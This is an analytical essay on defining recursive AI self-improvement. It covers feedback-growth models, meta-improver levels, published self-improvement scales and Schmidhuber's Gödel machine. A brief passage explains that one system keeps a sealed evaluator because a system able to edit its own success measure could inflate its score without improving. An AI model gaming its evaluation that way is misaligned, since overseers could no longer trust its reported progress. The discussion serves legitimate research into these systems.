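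In their basic model, p has two parts. One is the direct effect of existing ideas, which can make further ideas easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect has been well below 1, so steady growth has needed more and more research. The other part is a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. Its strength is the product of its two steps:

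p = (effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of AI capability on new improvements) × (effect of A on AI capability)

Each effect is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up improvement by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in A raises capability by 1 per cent. Then p = 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The loop through AI supplies more than half of the feedback, but percentage growth still slows unless people add more researchers or chips. If the 0.5 rises to 0.7, p becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates without such additions.

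Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for real AI development using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort brings the same percentage increase in efficiency. They estimated that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points. To sustain the loop, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

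They compared this threshold with a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, 6.5 points multiply research effort by only about 1.75, which is below the threshold. They think the survey figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below it. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they think the value of each extra point is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

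Even if p exceeds 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain to just under 2, and no further improvement to that process alone can raise it past 2.

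Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small extra improvement today leads to a larger or a smaller advantage after further development cycles. His answer is a *recursive reproduction number*, similar to the number of people that each infected person infects in an epidemic:

R = χ·a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that remains after testing, review and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The advantage grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

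Suppose a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, so that R is 0.75. If the developers get better at checking and adopting the AI's work, and this raises χ to 0.8, R rises to 1.2. The feedback now sustains itself, even though the AI model hasn't changed. If these quantities are constant and the development cycle has no delay, Burtsev's model reduces to the growth equation, with C as how cheaply the system can do a fixed set of tasks and p = 1 + χ·a − σ. R and p then pass 1 at the same point.

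Progress can therefore be fast without being self-sustaining. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers and computing power speed up development without changing R. A laboratory could advance quickly with R below 1, and one whose R had just passed 1 might show no visible acceleration. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast an advantage can grow. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes half a year to feed into the next system, the advantage cannot double faster than about every ten months, however much the laboratory spends.

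Burtsev also simulated progress towards a fixed limit on what one research approach can achieve. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to that limit and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 80 per cent of the way, and he set AGI 24 years away if AI gave no help with research. He then varied a:

| a | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | When R is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | never |
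| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | never |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | for a short time before AGI |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | until partway from AGI to ASI |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | until after ASI |

Burtsev had no measurements of a and chose its values to produce different patterns, so these results are not forecasts. In the row for a = 0.5, AI assistance brings ASI about 22 years closer even though the feedback never sustains itself. In every scenario R ends up below 1, because progress gets harder near the limit faster than the feedback can make up for it. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

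The loop may also run through several organisations. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each adds 0.5 to the other through published research and shared tools. The pair then has a reproduction number of 1.2, so together they can sustain feedback that neither could sustain alone.

### Whether a definition should require acceleration

In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain that they decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people apply it to any feedback from AI capability to AI development, some only to feedback that causes faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to fully autonomous development. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes examples going back to the 1960s. In one, from 2014, the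 philosopher Nick Bostrom treats an intelligence explosion as a possible result, writing that recursive self-improvement "might continue long enough" to cause one.

Bostrom's usage is the better one, because improving the improver and accelerating progress can each happen without the other. The bug fixer that never passes 150 has an improver that gets better every round, yet its progress slows. Progress can also accelerate while the improver stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI earns more money, and the money buys more computing power for training, which produces better AI. If this loop is strong enough, it accelerates progress even if nobody finds a better algorithm.

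Requiring acceleration would also make the label "recursive" depend on circumstances outside the system. The same improver could count as recursive while good ideas were plentiful, stop counting when they ran short, and count again after someone else's breakthrough. In Burtsev's model, a system with a = 3 would qualify for only part of its development, although its improver would also be getting better before and after that period.

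The definition of recursive self-improvement should leave open whether progress accelerates, so that evidence can settle the question. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or something else holds up the loop. Including acceleration in the definition would turn Good's most important claim into a matter of definition. The argument for including it is that most people worry about acceleration. METR studies recursive self-improvement to forecast how capable AI will become, and a system that stalls after a few rounds matters much less for that than one that keeps speeding up. But forecasters already call what they want to predict "self-sustaining acceleration", so they don't need "recursive self-improvement" to mean the same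 thing.

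## How many levels should a definition count?

A definition of recursive self-improvement needs to count only one level above the agent. The improver has to get better, but whatever changed it may stay the same. Some definitions are stricter, for the good reason that a procedure that never changes eventually runs out of useful things to do. But that reason applies equally to every further level a definition might add.

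### The regress

Write M, for *meta-improver*, for the procedure that revises the improver. It takes the place of R in the earlier formula:

Iₜ₊₁ = M(Iₜ)

In the bug fixer, A holds the recipes, I is the search that finds them, and M is the monthly rule that compares two searches and adopts the better one. The limit that Zhou and colleagues see in a fixed improver also applies to a fixed M. If the monthly rule only compares ways of sorting past failures, the system will sort failures very well after a year or two. But it will never start writing test programs to expose unreported bugs, because the rule never compares searches that do this.

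A further level helps. Let M′ revise M:

Mₜ₊₁ = M′(Mₜ)

M′ might detect that no version has won the monthly comparison for half a year, and widen the range of searches M can try until it includes the test-writing ones. But if M′ judges every version of M by the next month's repairs, it will drop any version whose searches take a year to produce better repairs. An M″ could correct that but would have its own limit. Each new level raises the limit, which then depends on the level at the top.

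A fixed M may still be able to reach any improver. If M writes random programs and tries each of them as an improver, it will eventually try the best one, but there are about 10³⁰¹ different programs of only 1,000 bits, so the search would take far too long to be useful. In such a case, the fixed M limits how quickly the system finds better improvers. A good M with a wide range could leave a system room to improve for a very long time. The regress shows that something always stays fixed, but not that the fixed part is what holds a particular system back.

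### A learning rule that a machine discovered

Several definitions accept a changing improver and do not mention M. Han and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as ordinary retained change plus revision of the improver. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* uses "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists four criteria for recursive self-design: a target system that people can inspect, a modifier at the meta-level, selection guided by feedback, and recursive continuation. The criteria do not require a modifier of the modifier.

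Meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, is the hard case for definitions of this kind. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and its learning rule is the calculation that turns its experience into changes to itself. People normally write that rule, but in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a system find one. Lehman's commentary on the work, *AI that develops its own algorithms* (2025), describes the loop. A population of agents plays games and learns using a rule supplied by a neural network, the meta-network. A meta-learning algorithm that the researchers wrote then uses the agents' experience to improve the meta-network, and the process repeats. The agents are A, the meta-network is I, and the meta-learning algorithm is M, which the loop does not change.

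According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, the version of the discovered rule called Disco57 reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86 on Atari games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. It also worked on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack. Oh and colleagues found that the network had learned to predict quantities nobody had specified, such as upcoming events with large rewards.

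This is a rung 3 system with a real gain at the improver, so a definition that requires only a changing improver has to accept it. But the definition covers only the discovery run, in which each improved meta-network trains the agents whose experience improves the next one. If someone freezes the finished rule and uses it to train a new agent, the improver no longer changes, and the new agent's learning is ordinary self-improvement. The definition also excludes most automated tuning of machine-learning software. Zhou and colleagues observe that such tools usually search afresh for each problem, so later rounds do not inherit what an earlier search found. These limits matter because the definition may otherwise look too generous. Researchers have worked on meta-learning for decades, and few of them would have said that they were building recursively self-improving machines.

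The same work also shows that a fixed M can produce better rules when it receives more varied experience. A second version, Disco103, learned from a more diverse set of environments and did better than Disco57. The missing fourth rung was therefore not yet what limited the meta-learning algorithm.

### Requiring the meta-improver to change

Other authors would still not call such a run "recursive". Yampolskiy's strong class and Chalmers's argument both require the improved system to do the next round of improving. Luo and colleagues treat "Does the new procedure teach better?" as a question about procedure improvement and "Does the improved improver improve itself?" as the question about recursion. To meet the second test, the updated improver has to revise itself, and the revised version has to outperform it. The meta-network that Oh and colleagues discovered teaches better, but it never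 proposes changes to itself.

Niu and colleagues take a middle position. They count agents that modify themselves as recursive self-improvement and call it "a deeper form" when the system also modifies how it generates later changes. One of their examples is MetaSkill-Evolve, which updates its task skills faster than the skill that controls the improvement process. Another is Hyperagents, where the agent that makes the improvements can also be edited.

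The case for requiring a changing M rests on feedback. On rung 3 a better recipe search does not help the monthly rule, so improvement flows from M to I to A, with little or nothing flowing back. When a better learning rule produces better players, those players may get further into the games and so give M more useful experience, but M makes no better use of that experience than before.

If the reason for the requirement is feedback, a definition should require the levels to form a loop, rather than require a certain number of them. A bug fixer could have ten levels, in which level 10 revises level 9, level 9 revises level 8, and so on down to the recipes. Nine of the ten would change, and a definition that counted levels would rate it far above rung 4, but a better recipe search would not improve any level above it. If the reason is instead the limit that a fixed M imposes, the fixed level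 10 imposes one too, so neither reason favors rung 4 in particular.

### When the levels merge

In a loop, the improver works on itself, and the line for M disappears:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(Iₜ)

The Gödel machine is the standard theoretical example, a single program designed to be able to rewrite any of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting. A definition could reserve "recursive" for systems like this.

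*Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (Lu, Towers and Foerster, 2023) uses a simple model to compare a tower of levels with a loop. Each individual in a simulated population is a short list of numbers, the first of which is its score. In every generation the score rises by the second number, the second number rises by the third, and so on down the list, with some random noise in each. The last number changes only through noise. The score corresponds to the agent's ability, the second number to the strength of I, the third to the strength of M and the fourth to the strength of M′. In the looped version, the last number also doubles every generation.

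The arithmetic is easy to follow without noise or selection. Start every number at 0 except the last, which starts at 1, and the scores are:

| Design | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | Generation 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed I | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Fixed M | 45 | 190 | 780 |
| Fixed M′ | 120 | 1,140 | 9,880 |
| I that adds to itself | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | about 1.1 trillion |

Lu and colleagues ran the full version with a population of 2,048, keeping the two best individuals each time, and repeated it with 1,024 random seeds. With n levels above the score, the score grew roughly as tⁿ, so no finite number of levels gives exponential growth. The score grew exponentially in the looped version, where one level acts on itself.

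Lu and colleagues also found that extra levels made almost no difference when only the single best individual survived each generation. The third number in the list needs two generations to affect the score. If everyone descends from one survivor, there are no competing lineages left by then, so selection cannot favour one for having a better third number. With two or more survivors, several lineages continue, and the one with the better third number can pull ahead. Lu and colleagues prove this for lists of any length. The same list has the same number of levels under both selection rules, so counting the levels in a design does not show how many of them contribute to improvement.

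Extra levels are not always an advantage, even when they work. In a second experiment, the first number had to track a moving target, and Lu and colleagues measured its average error over 4,096 generations. They tuned the amount of noise for each experiment.

| Target | One level above the score | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
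| sin(t) | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(t·sin(t)) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

On the most irregular target, each level roughly halved the error. On a straight line, three levels did about 135 times worse than one, probably because a single number can hold the line's constant slope and the others only add noise. On t², a second level helped a great deal and a third helped a little more.

This is the cleanest test of an added level among the works that count levels, but it is a toy. Nothing in the first experiment gets harder as the score rises, whereas in a real system rising difficulty can cancel any of these growth patterns. Lu and colleagues also say that their exact form of self-reference is probably unsuitable in most settings. More important for a definition, the looped version still has fixed parts, since the selection rule, the size of the noise and the definition of the score never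 change. Merging the levels removes the need to count them, but the regress still has an unchanging top.

Levels can also merge to different degrees. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, in which the same language model fills every role that needs a model, from proposing changes to scheduling them. One of the system's operations trains that model, so each training run can change the behaviour of A, I and M together, although no component rewrites its own code. It is hard to say whether this system has three levels or one.

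### One program, several counts

This difficulty suggests a more sceptical answer, that the number of levels depends on how one divides the program and so cannot carry a definition. The model that Lu and colleagues used makes the point exactly. It is possible to describe their list of numbers as a tower of levels, each revising the one below. It is also possible to treat the whole list as a single object that every generation multiplies by the same table of numbers and adds noise to:

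| | Score | I | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New I | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New M | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table never changes, so on this description the system has one fixed rule and no changing levels. The looped version differs only in having a 2 instead of a 1 in the bottom right corner. Both descriptions are correct and predict the same scores.

We can merge the levels of any program in this way, by putting the agent, the improver and the meta-improver together into one state S. Then S(t+1) = F(S(t)) for some fixed F, if only because the processor always executes instructions the same way. We can also find more levels. Suppose the bug fixer's improver tests each new recipe on 20 old bugs, and one line of its code raises the number of test bugs by 1 whenever a bad recipe gets through. The program behaves the same however we describe it. If we count the number as part of the improver,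 that line is an M and the system is on rung 3. If we count it as a note that a fixed improver reads, the system is on rung 2.

The sceptical answer is right about the count, but not every dividing line is arbitrary. The task itself separates the agent from the rest of the system, since the agent is whatever part turns a bug report into a patch, and the tests score that patch. Everything else affects the score only by changing later agents. We can therefore test the bug fixer with the rising number by giving its old and new settings the same agent and the same budget, then comparing the bug fixers they produce. The result doesn't depend on whether the number counts as part of I.

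No such outside marker separates I from M. Engineers can test M if it is in its own file, but the number of runs multiplies. If judging one improver fairly takes 20 runs, then judging a meta-improver by 20 of the improvers it produces takes 400. M's contribution and I's also both show up in how good the later agents are.

One level is therefore the right minimum. It relies on the only division that the task supplies, and systems on rung 3, systems on rung 4 and merged systems can all meet it. A definition that stopped at rung 2 would include every program that stores what it learns, while one that began at rung 4 would depend on how programmers had arranged the code. The drawback of a one-level minimum is that systems with a narrow M qualify even though they may soon stall. To address this, anyone claiming that a system improves recursively can say what the fixed part is. *How Could AI Eliminate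 Humanity?* similarly requires anyone who claims a more autonomous kind of recursion to specify how much humans are involved, and where.

### Where three recent scales put the line

Published scales of self-improvement differ in what their levels measure. *The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan and colleagues, 2026), a September preprint, has five levels. According to the outline in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the first stage carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed, and at the next it chooses how to upgrade itself. Later it decides what experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the final stage it persistently refines the methods for improving AI. These are stages of autonomy, with the AI making a growing share of the decisions. Han and colleagues, comparing that scale with their own, also distinguish autonomy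 from the strength of the evidence for an improvement.

Zhou and colleagues' L0 to L5 scale grades robots both by whether a retained change affects the robot's ability or its improvement procedure, and by whether the gain shows on the same task or on different ones. A system at L3 has a fixed improver whose gains carry over to other tasks, while one at L2 has changed its improver but gained only on a single task. L3 is therefore broader than L2 but less recursive. MetaRSI-v1 has three nested levels that differ in what they change. Its *operators* edit the training data, the harness or the model's weights. A scheduling agent above them decides the order in which they run and can rewrite how each one proposes changes. A meta-agent revises the scheduler's policy after each completed round of improvement, which Tan and colleagues call a term.

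| Scale | What a higher number means | Where the improver changes | Where "recursive" begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, five stages | The AI decides more | Stage 5 | Improvements persist and successors inherit them |
| Zhou and colleagues, L0 to L5 | The change goes deeper, the gain reaches further, or the evidence is stronger | L2, L4 and L5 | L5 |
| Tan and colleagues, three levels | The component changes a rule that governs the level below | Middle level | Lowest level, whose operators already carry the name "RSI" |

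Under these conventions, a bug fixer that stores recipes but whose improver does not change could be at the first stage of one scale, at L1 or L3 of a second if that scale for robots were extended to software, and a case of "Harness-RSI" on the third. Only Zhou and colleagues would not call it recursive.

Their L5 requires everything in L4 plus evidence that each updated procedure beats its predecessor under equal conditions, but it adds no further level of revision. They also let the improvement procedure act on itself, with no separate M. This is close to the one-level minimum, with two added requirements that suit a scale for robots. The gain must extend across tasks, and the changes must come from physical experience, real or simulated. They conclude that the literature they surveyed has not yet demonstrated L5.

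Even requiring gains across tasks rules out many candidates. Zhou and colleagues count two tasks as different only if they need different skills or the same skills in another order. Lifting a cup from a table and lifting it from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but fetching it from inside a closed cabinet is a different one because it also requires opening a door. Five of the seven evaluation protocols they examined failed to establish gains on different tasks. Eureka, which rewrites reward code, optimised a separate reward for each of 29 tasks and tested each resulting policy only on the task its reward was written for.

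The autonomy scale is harder to apply to particular systems. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, which made modest improvements to a language model with 30 billion parameters over four rounds. It tested training techniques and used the results to change how it approached later experiments. The phrase "how it approached" could mean that the system chose each experiment based on earlier results, as any competent fixed procedure does, or that it changed its method of choosing. In the same article, Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, says that the five stages describe a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

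Other authors avoid a single scale of levels. Chen and colleagues' survey of AI self-improvement sorts improvement into four categories and also by how far each loop is closed. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes each method by nine design choices, such as what it updates, what produces the update and which criterion decides whether to keep it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that its three dimensions need not increase together. These descriptions keep more information than a level number, and they work well alongside a definition with a single threshold.

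Numbering the levels does not show that any given level contributes anything. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* illustrates how easily a gain can have another source. Its system, which it describes as reaching the first three of the five stages of Duan and colleagues, uses a language model to write and repair programs that let a simulated robot handle objects. The improver stays the same, since the model's weights, instructions and method of diagnosis never change. In all eight controlled campaigns, repairing the previous program gave a better result than rewriting it from scratch. When the comparison allowed for keeping the best of several attempts, repair led by only 5 to 3. In three campaigns, a further control kept the previous program but withheld the system's feedback on practice layouts, and most of the gain remained. The programs improved from round to round mainly because each one started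 from the last.

The equivalent control for MetaRSI-v1 would be a copy whose scheduling policy stays frozen while everything else runs on the same budget. Tan and colleagues instead rule out a stronger outside model as the source of any gain, because the model under improvement fills every role.

They also keep a sealed evaluator outside all three levels. It scores the final system on its own held-out tasks, and no component may edit it, because a system that can change what counts as success can raise its score without getting any better. Part of the limit on improvement therefore stays the same however many levels are added. Tan and colleagues counted 55 working improvement loops across 22 fields, 53 of them in fields whose practical work could be checked by tests, simulation or reproducing a published result. Across the 17 fields for which they also had a measure of how much models know,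 fields that were harder to check tended to have fewer loops, even after controlling for knowledge (partial correlation −0.67). Knowledge predicted the number of loops less clearly after controlling for ease of checking (0.45, not statistically significant). They assigned the difficulty grades themselves, and a correlation over 17 fields is modest evidence, but it fits the regress argument. In history or philosophy, where they found no machine-checkable target, I, M and M′ would all depend on the same missing test.

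## Must a system be able to rewrite all of itself?

A system can improve recursively without being able to rewrite all of itself, and having that ability does not guarantee that its improver will get better. The requirement is still worth examining because full self-reference has a precise mathematical model. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can replace any part of its own software, including the part that searches for replacements, once it has proved that the replacement is useful. Nobody has built a full version of the design, which was inspired by Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on self-referential statements and is named after him.

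### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer whose software starts with two parts that run side by side. The *solver* does the task and earns rewards. It can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The *proof searcher* looks for better software. If the bug fixer were a Gödel machine, its solver would repair programs and earn a point for each success, and its proof searcher would be the improver.

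The machine's goal is to maximise its *utility*, the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the last time step, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. The designer writes these axioms into the initial software.

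| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 unless a jump is due |
| Reward | What each input is worth and what each action costs | Total reward rises by 3 when a certain input arrives |
| Environment | What the machine may assume about the outside world | Some unknown computer program produces the inputs |
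| Initial state | The memory at the first step, including all the software | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u |

The software also contains the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability.

The initial-state axioms require the program to contain a complete description of itself. This looks impossible, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on. A program can avoid the problem by using one piece of text in two ways, as in this instruction:

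Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it writes out the whole line again. Schmidhuber relies on this possibility when he points out that software can include a program that prints that software.

The proof searcher tests many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls *proof techniques*. Each one writes a proof and may read any part of the machine's memory, including the searcher's own code, but can build the proof only through six built-in instructions. One instruction copies in an axiom, and another derives a new line from two earlier lines by a rule of logic. A third turns what the machine currently observes in its memory into a line of the proof, so the results of experiments can count as evidence. None of the six can add an invalid line, so the machine does not need to check finished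 proofs for mistakes.

A proof technique also writes a candidate replacement for the software. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof has this form:

u(switch to the replacement at time t₁) > u(keep the present software at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If t₁ has not passed, the machine waits until then and hands control to the replacement. The replacement may overwrite everything except a few areas that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

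### One proof for every level

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of everything the present software might still find. Suppose the bug fixer is a Gödel machine with 1,000 hours left, earning 10 points an hour. Its searcher has found a replacement that would delete the searcher and use the freed computing time to earn 12 points an hour. Switching is worth 12,000 points. But suppose the searcher, if kept, would find a way to earn 15 points an hour after another 200 hours. Keeping the present software is then worth 200 × 10 + 800 × 15 = 14,000 points, so the inequality is false and the search continues. If the better method were 700 hours away, keeping the present software would be worth only 11,500 points, and the machine would switch if it could prove all of this.

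Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* generalises the example. If the axioms are consistent, installing a replacement that passes the test is always better than waiting for the searcher to find another. The machine therefore never accepts a small gain that would make it miss a larger one it would have found later.

For the same reason, Schmidhuber holds that the design merges all meta-levels into one. In the previous section, the bug fixer had a search procedure I, a monthly rule M that revised I, and possibly an M′ that revised M. A Gödel machine doesn't need these separate levels. Its proof searcher can propose changes to itself, and a proof that a change is useful accounts for the value of all later changes it makes possible.

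The theorem is more limited than its name may suggest. It depends on the machine's axioms, so a machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. It also depends on the proof searcher that the designer chose. If the searcher is poor, waiting for it to find something better has little value, so a mediocre replacement can pass. The theorem applies only to replacements that the machine has proved useful, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever find one.

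### The price of requiring proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine, even with unlimited computing power, must therefore ignore useful rewrites whose usefulness it cannot prove. One can construct environments in which it can never prove that any rewrite is useful, so the proof searcher runs until the end of the machine's life and changes nothing. The solver may still learn from its rewards, but that is ordinary self-improvement, even though the machine is allowed to rewrite all of itself.

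Schmidhuber replies that "humans cannot do much either" if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. This overlooks that people often adopt improvements after trying them, without proof. A Gödel machine differs from people less than this suggests, because it can use observations in its proofs and only has to show that a rewrite is better on average. But it still needs an axiom that connects past test results with future rewards, and a proof that uses it.

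Finding the proof may be the greater obstacle. Schmidhuber's searcher works in phases, doubling the total time allowed in each new phase and giving short proof techniques more of it than long ones. If P is the probability it assigns to a technique that would find the proof in f steps, the search takes at most roughly f/P steps. He calls this the optimal order of complexity because 1/P does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

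The constant can still be enormous. In a language with 64 instructions, a ten-instruction proof technique has a probability of 1 in 64¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search could take about 10²¹ steps, or more than 30,000 years at a billion steps a second. Ten instructions are also very few for a program that must prove a fact about a whole software system. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own searcher and reuse earlier proof techniques, and that designers can add helpful theorems to the axioms at the start. He leaves open which theorems a practical machine should start with. The machine also has to find the first useful proof before any of its own improvements can help.

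Some proofs should be easy. To justify making part of the searcher twice as fast, the machine only has to show that the change would save more time than it takes, without calculating either amount exactly. But Yampolskiy excluded pure gains in speed from recursive self-improvement.

Schmidhuber's group had earlier built systems that did not rely on proofs. In these systems, the program can modify the instructions that modify it. A procedure called the success-story algorithm periodically undoes modifications that did not lead to faster accumulation of reward. Schmidhuber considers this much weaker in theory, since it measures whether past changes helped and cannot guarantee that they were the best available. Unlike the Gödel machine, though, these systems ran and solved tasks.

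### What stays fixed

Schmidhuber stresses that all of the Gödel machine's software can be modified. This is true of the program's text, but the initial choices still determine what can replace them.

| Part of the machine | Can it change? | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and proof searcher | Yes | The machine must prove from its present axioms that the change is useful |
| Axioms | Yes | The old axioms must justify the new ones |
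| Utility function | Yes | The new function must be better according to the old one |
| Original hardware | No | The machine can build faster hardware if it can prove that this is worthwhile |
| Clock and other reserved memory | No | The hardware controls them |

For example, the machine might replace its axioms with theorems that follow from them, which would shorten later proofs but would not let it prove anything it couldn't prove before. Schmidhuber also argues that the machine could not adopt a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards, because its present utility function would have to rate the switch as an improvement. The regress of levels therefore ends in the axioms and utility function that the designer wrote at the start.

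No program could meet a definition that required nothing to stay fixed. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proves that one unchanging program can run any sequence of changing improvers. The proof stores the improver of round t as code Fₜ, together with its data rₜ. In each round, a fixed *interpreter* runs Fₜ on rₜ to produce Fₜ₊₁ and rₜ₊₁ for the next round. This reproduces every finite history of this kind exactly, including one in which each improver completely rewrites the next.

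The same history can then be described correctly either as an improver rewriting itself or as an unchanging program processing a file that changes. A self-editing bug fixer written in Python fits both descriptions, because the Python interpreter stays the same while the bug fixer's code changes. The Gödel machine also fits both, with its processor as the interpreter.

A fixed interpreter can be less restrictive than a fixed improver, however. A general-purpose interpreter can run any program, so it does not limit which improvers a system can reach. It does add computation, which Sunehag bounds by a polynomial in the number of steps and the lengths of the code, data, inputs and outputs. This could change which of two improvers appears to need less computation, so he recommends comparing them on the same interpreter. A fixed rule that allows only recipes for missing values would prevent the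 bug fixer from reaching most improvers, however fast its interpreter was. A useful definition must therefore depend on what the fixed part prevents, rather than on whether there is one.

### Better improvers without self-reference

Good's sequence of machines suggests that self-reference is unnecessary, since M1 can design M2 without changing its own code. Suppose the bug fixer writes a new bug fixer in a different programming language, with a better search for recipes, and never opens its own files. The new one finds better recipes than the old one would have found from the same starting point. If it then writes a third that is better still, the first two have each produced a better improver without rewriting themselves.

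Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement fits such a sequence. A round shows *positive recursive gain* if it meets two conditions:

1. The system helped to produce its successor, so that changing some part of the system would have changed how the successor came about.
2. An improvement of the same size costs the successor less work than it would cost the system that produced it, or the successor gets a larger one from equal resources.

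Recursive improvement is a chain of such rounds. The criterion does not require any system in the chain to read or edit its own code.

Sunehag illustrates this with a program that never changes. A catalogue lists the sixteen four-digit binary words in arbitrary order, and the program has to find the position of 0000. It splits the list by the first digit, then splits the group that begins with 0 by the second digit, and continues until it has isolated the word. It also keeps the groups it did not need, so when it later has to find 1000, it can start with the group that begins with 1. The four rounds of searching take 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions. Each round brings the same improvement, making two more words quick to find, but takes fewer instructions than the one before. If Sunehag removes the first split that the program made in round 1, round 2 takes 735 instructions again, so the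 saving comes from the work kept from round 1.

This example is small, and many programmers would call it indexing rather than self-improvement. The process ends after four rounds because nothing is left to sort, and each round takes less work because the remaining groups are smaller. Still, it shows that a retained change to an improver can be in its data as well as in its code. Sunehag also proves that the work in such a chain can fall only a finite number of times if the size of the improvement and the input stay the same, because each fall saves at least one step. A longer chain needs larger improvements or different inputs.

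### Rewriting oneself without improving

The Gödel machine is also the best evidence that full self-reference is not sufficient. Schmidhuber thinks that in an environment where the highest reward comes from repeating a simple action for ever, as quickly as possible, his machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to free up time for the action. This rewrite would be optimal by his theorem, but the machine would have used its ability to rewrite its own code to remove that ability. The bug fixer that switched to 12 points an hour did the same.

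Less drastic rewrites can also leave the improver no better. The machine might change only its solver, which is ordinary self-improvement. Or it might change only how it divides time between the solver and the searcher. If the solver gets a larger share, the machine earns more but finds later rewrites more slowly.

In practice, giving a system access to its own code can do harm. Eurisko could edit its control code, but every edit caused bugs. Suppose a bug fixer can change every file it runs on, but its changes are almost random and the tests reject nearly all of them. Another system can change only its search procedure, and each month it finds a version that produces better recipes. Only the second system has an improver that gets better, although the first has far more self-reference. A definition that required full self-reference would exclude the second and leave open whether the first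 qualified.

### The case for more self-reference

One of two serious arguments for requiring a system to be able to rewrite all of itself is that people otherwise still design its top level. Meta-learning automates the design of learning algorithms, but someone has to write the algorithm that searches for them, as Oh and colleagues did for their meta-network. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, want to remove this hand-made part. Their neural network modifies itself, including how it makes modifications, and versions that perform better get more computing time. They tested the idea on small problems, such as choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs.

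If the top-level procedure is what holds a system back, a system that can revise it has an advantage over one that must wait for engineers to do so. That is a good reason to build self-referential systems, but a weaker reason to make self-reference part of the definition of recursive self-improvement. People also design the rule that gives more computing time to better versions, though it is much simpler than the algorithm it replaces, so self-reference reduces human design without eliminating it.

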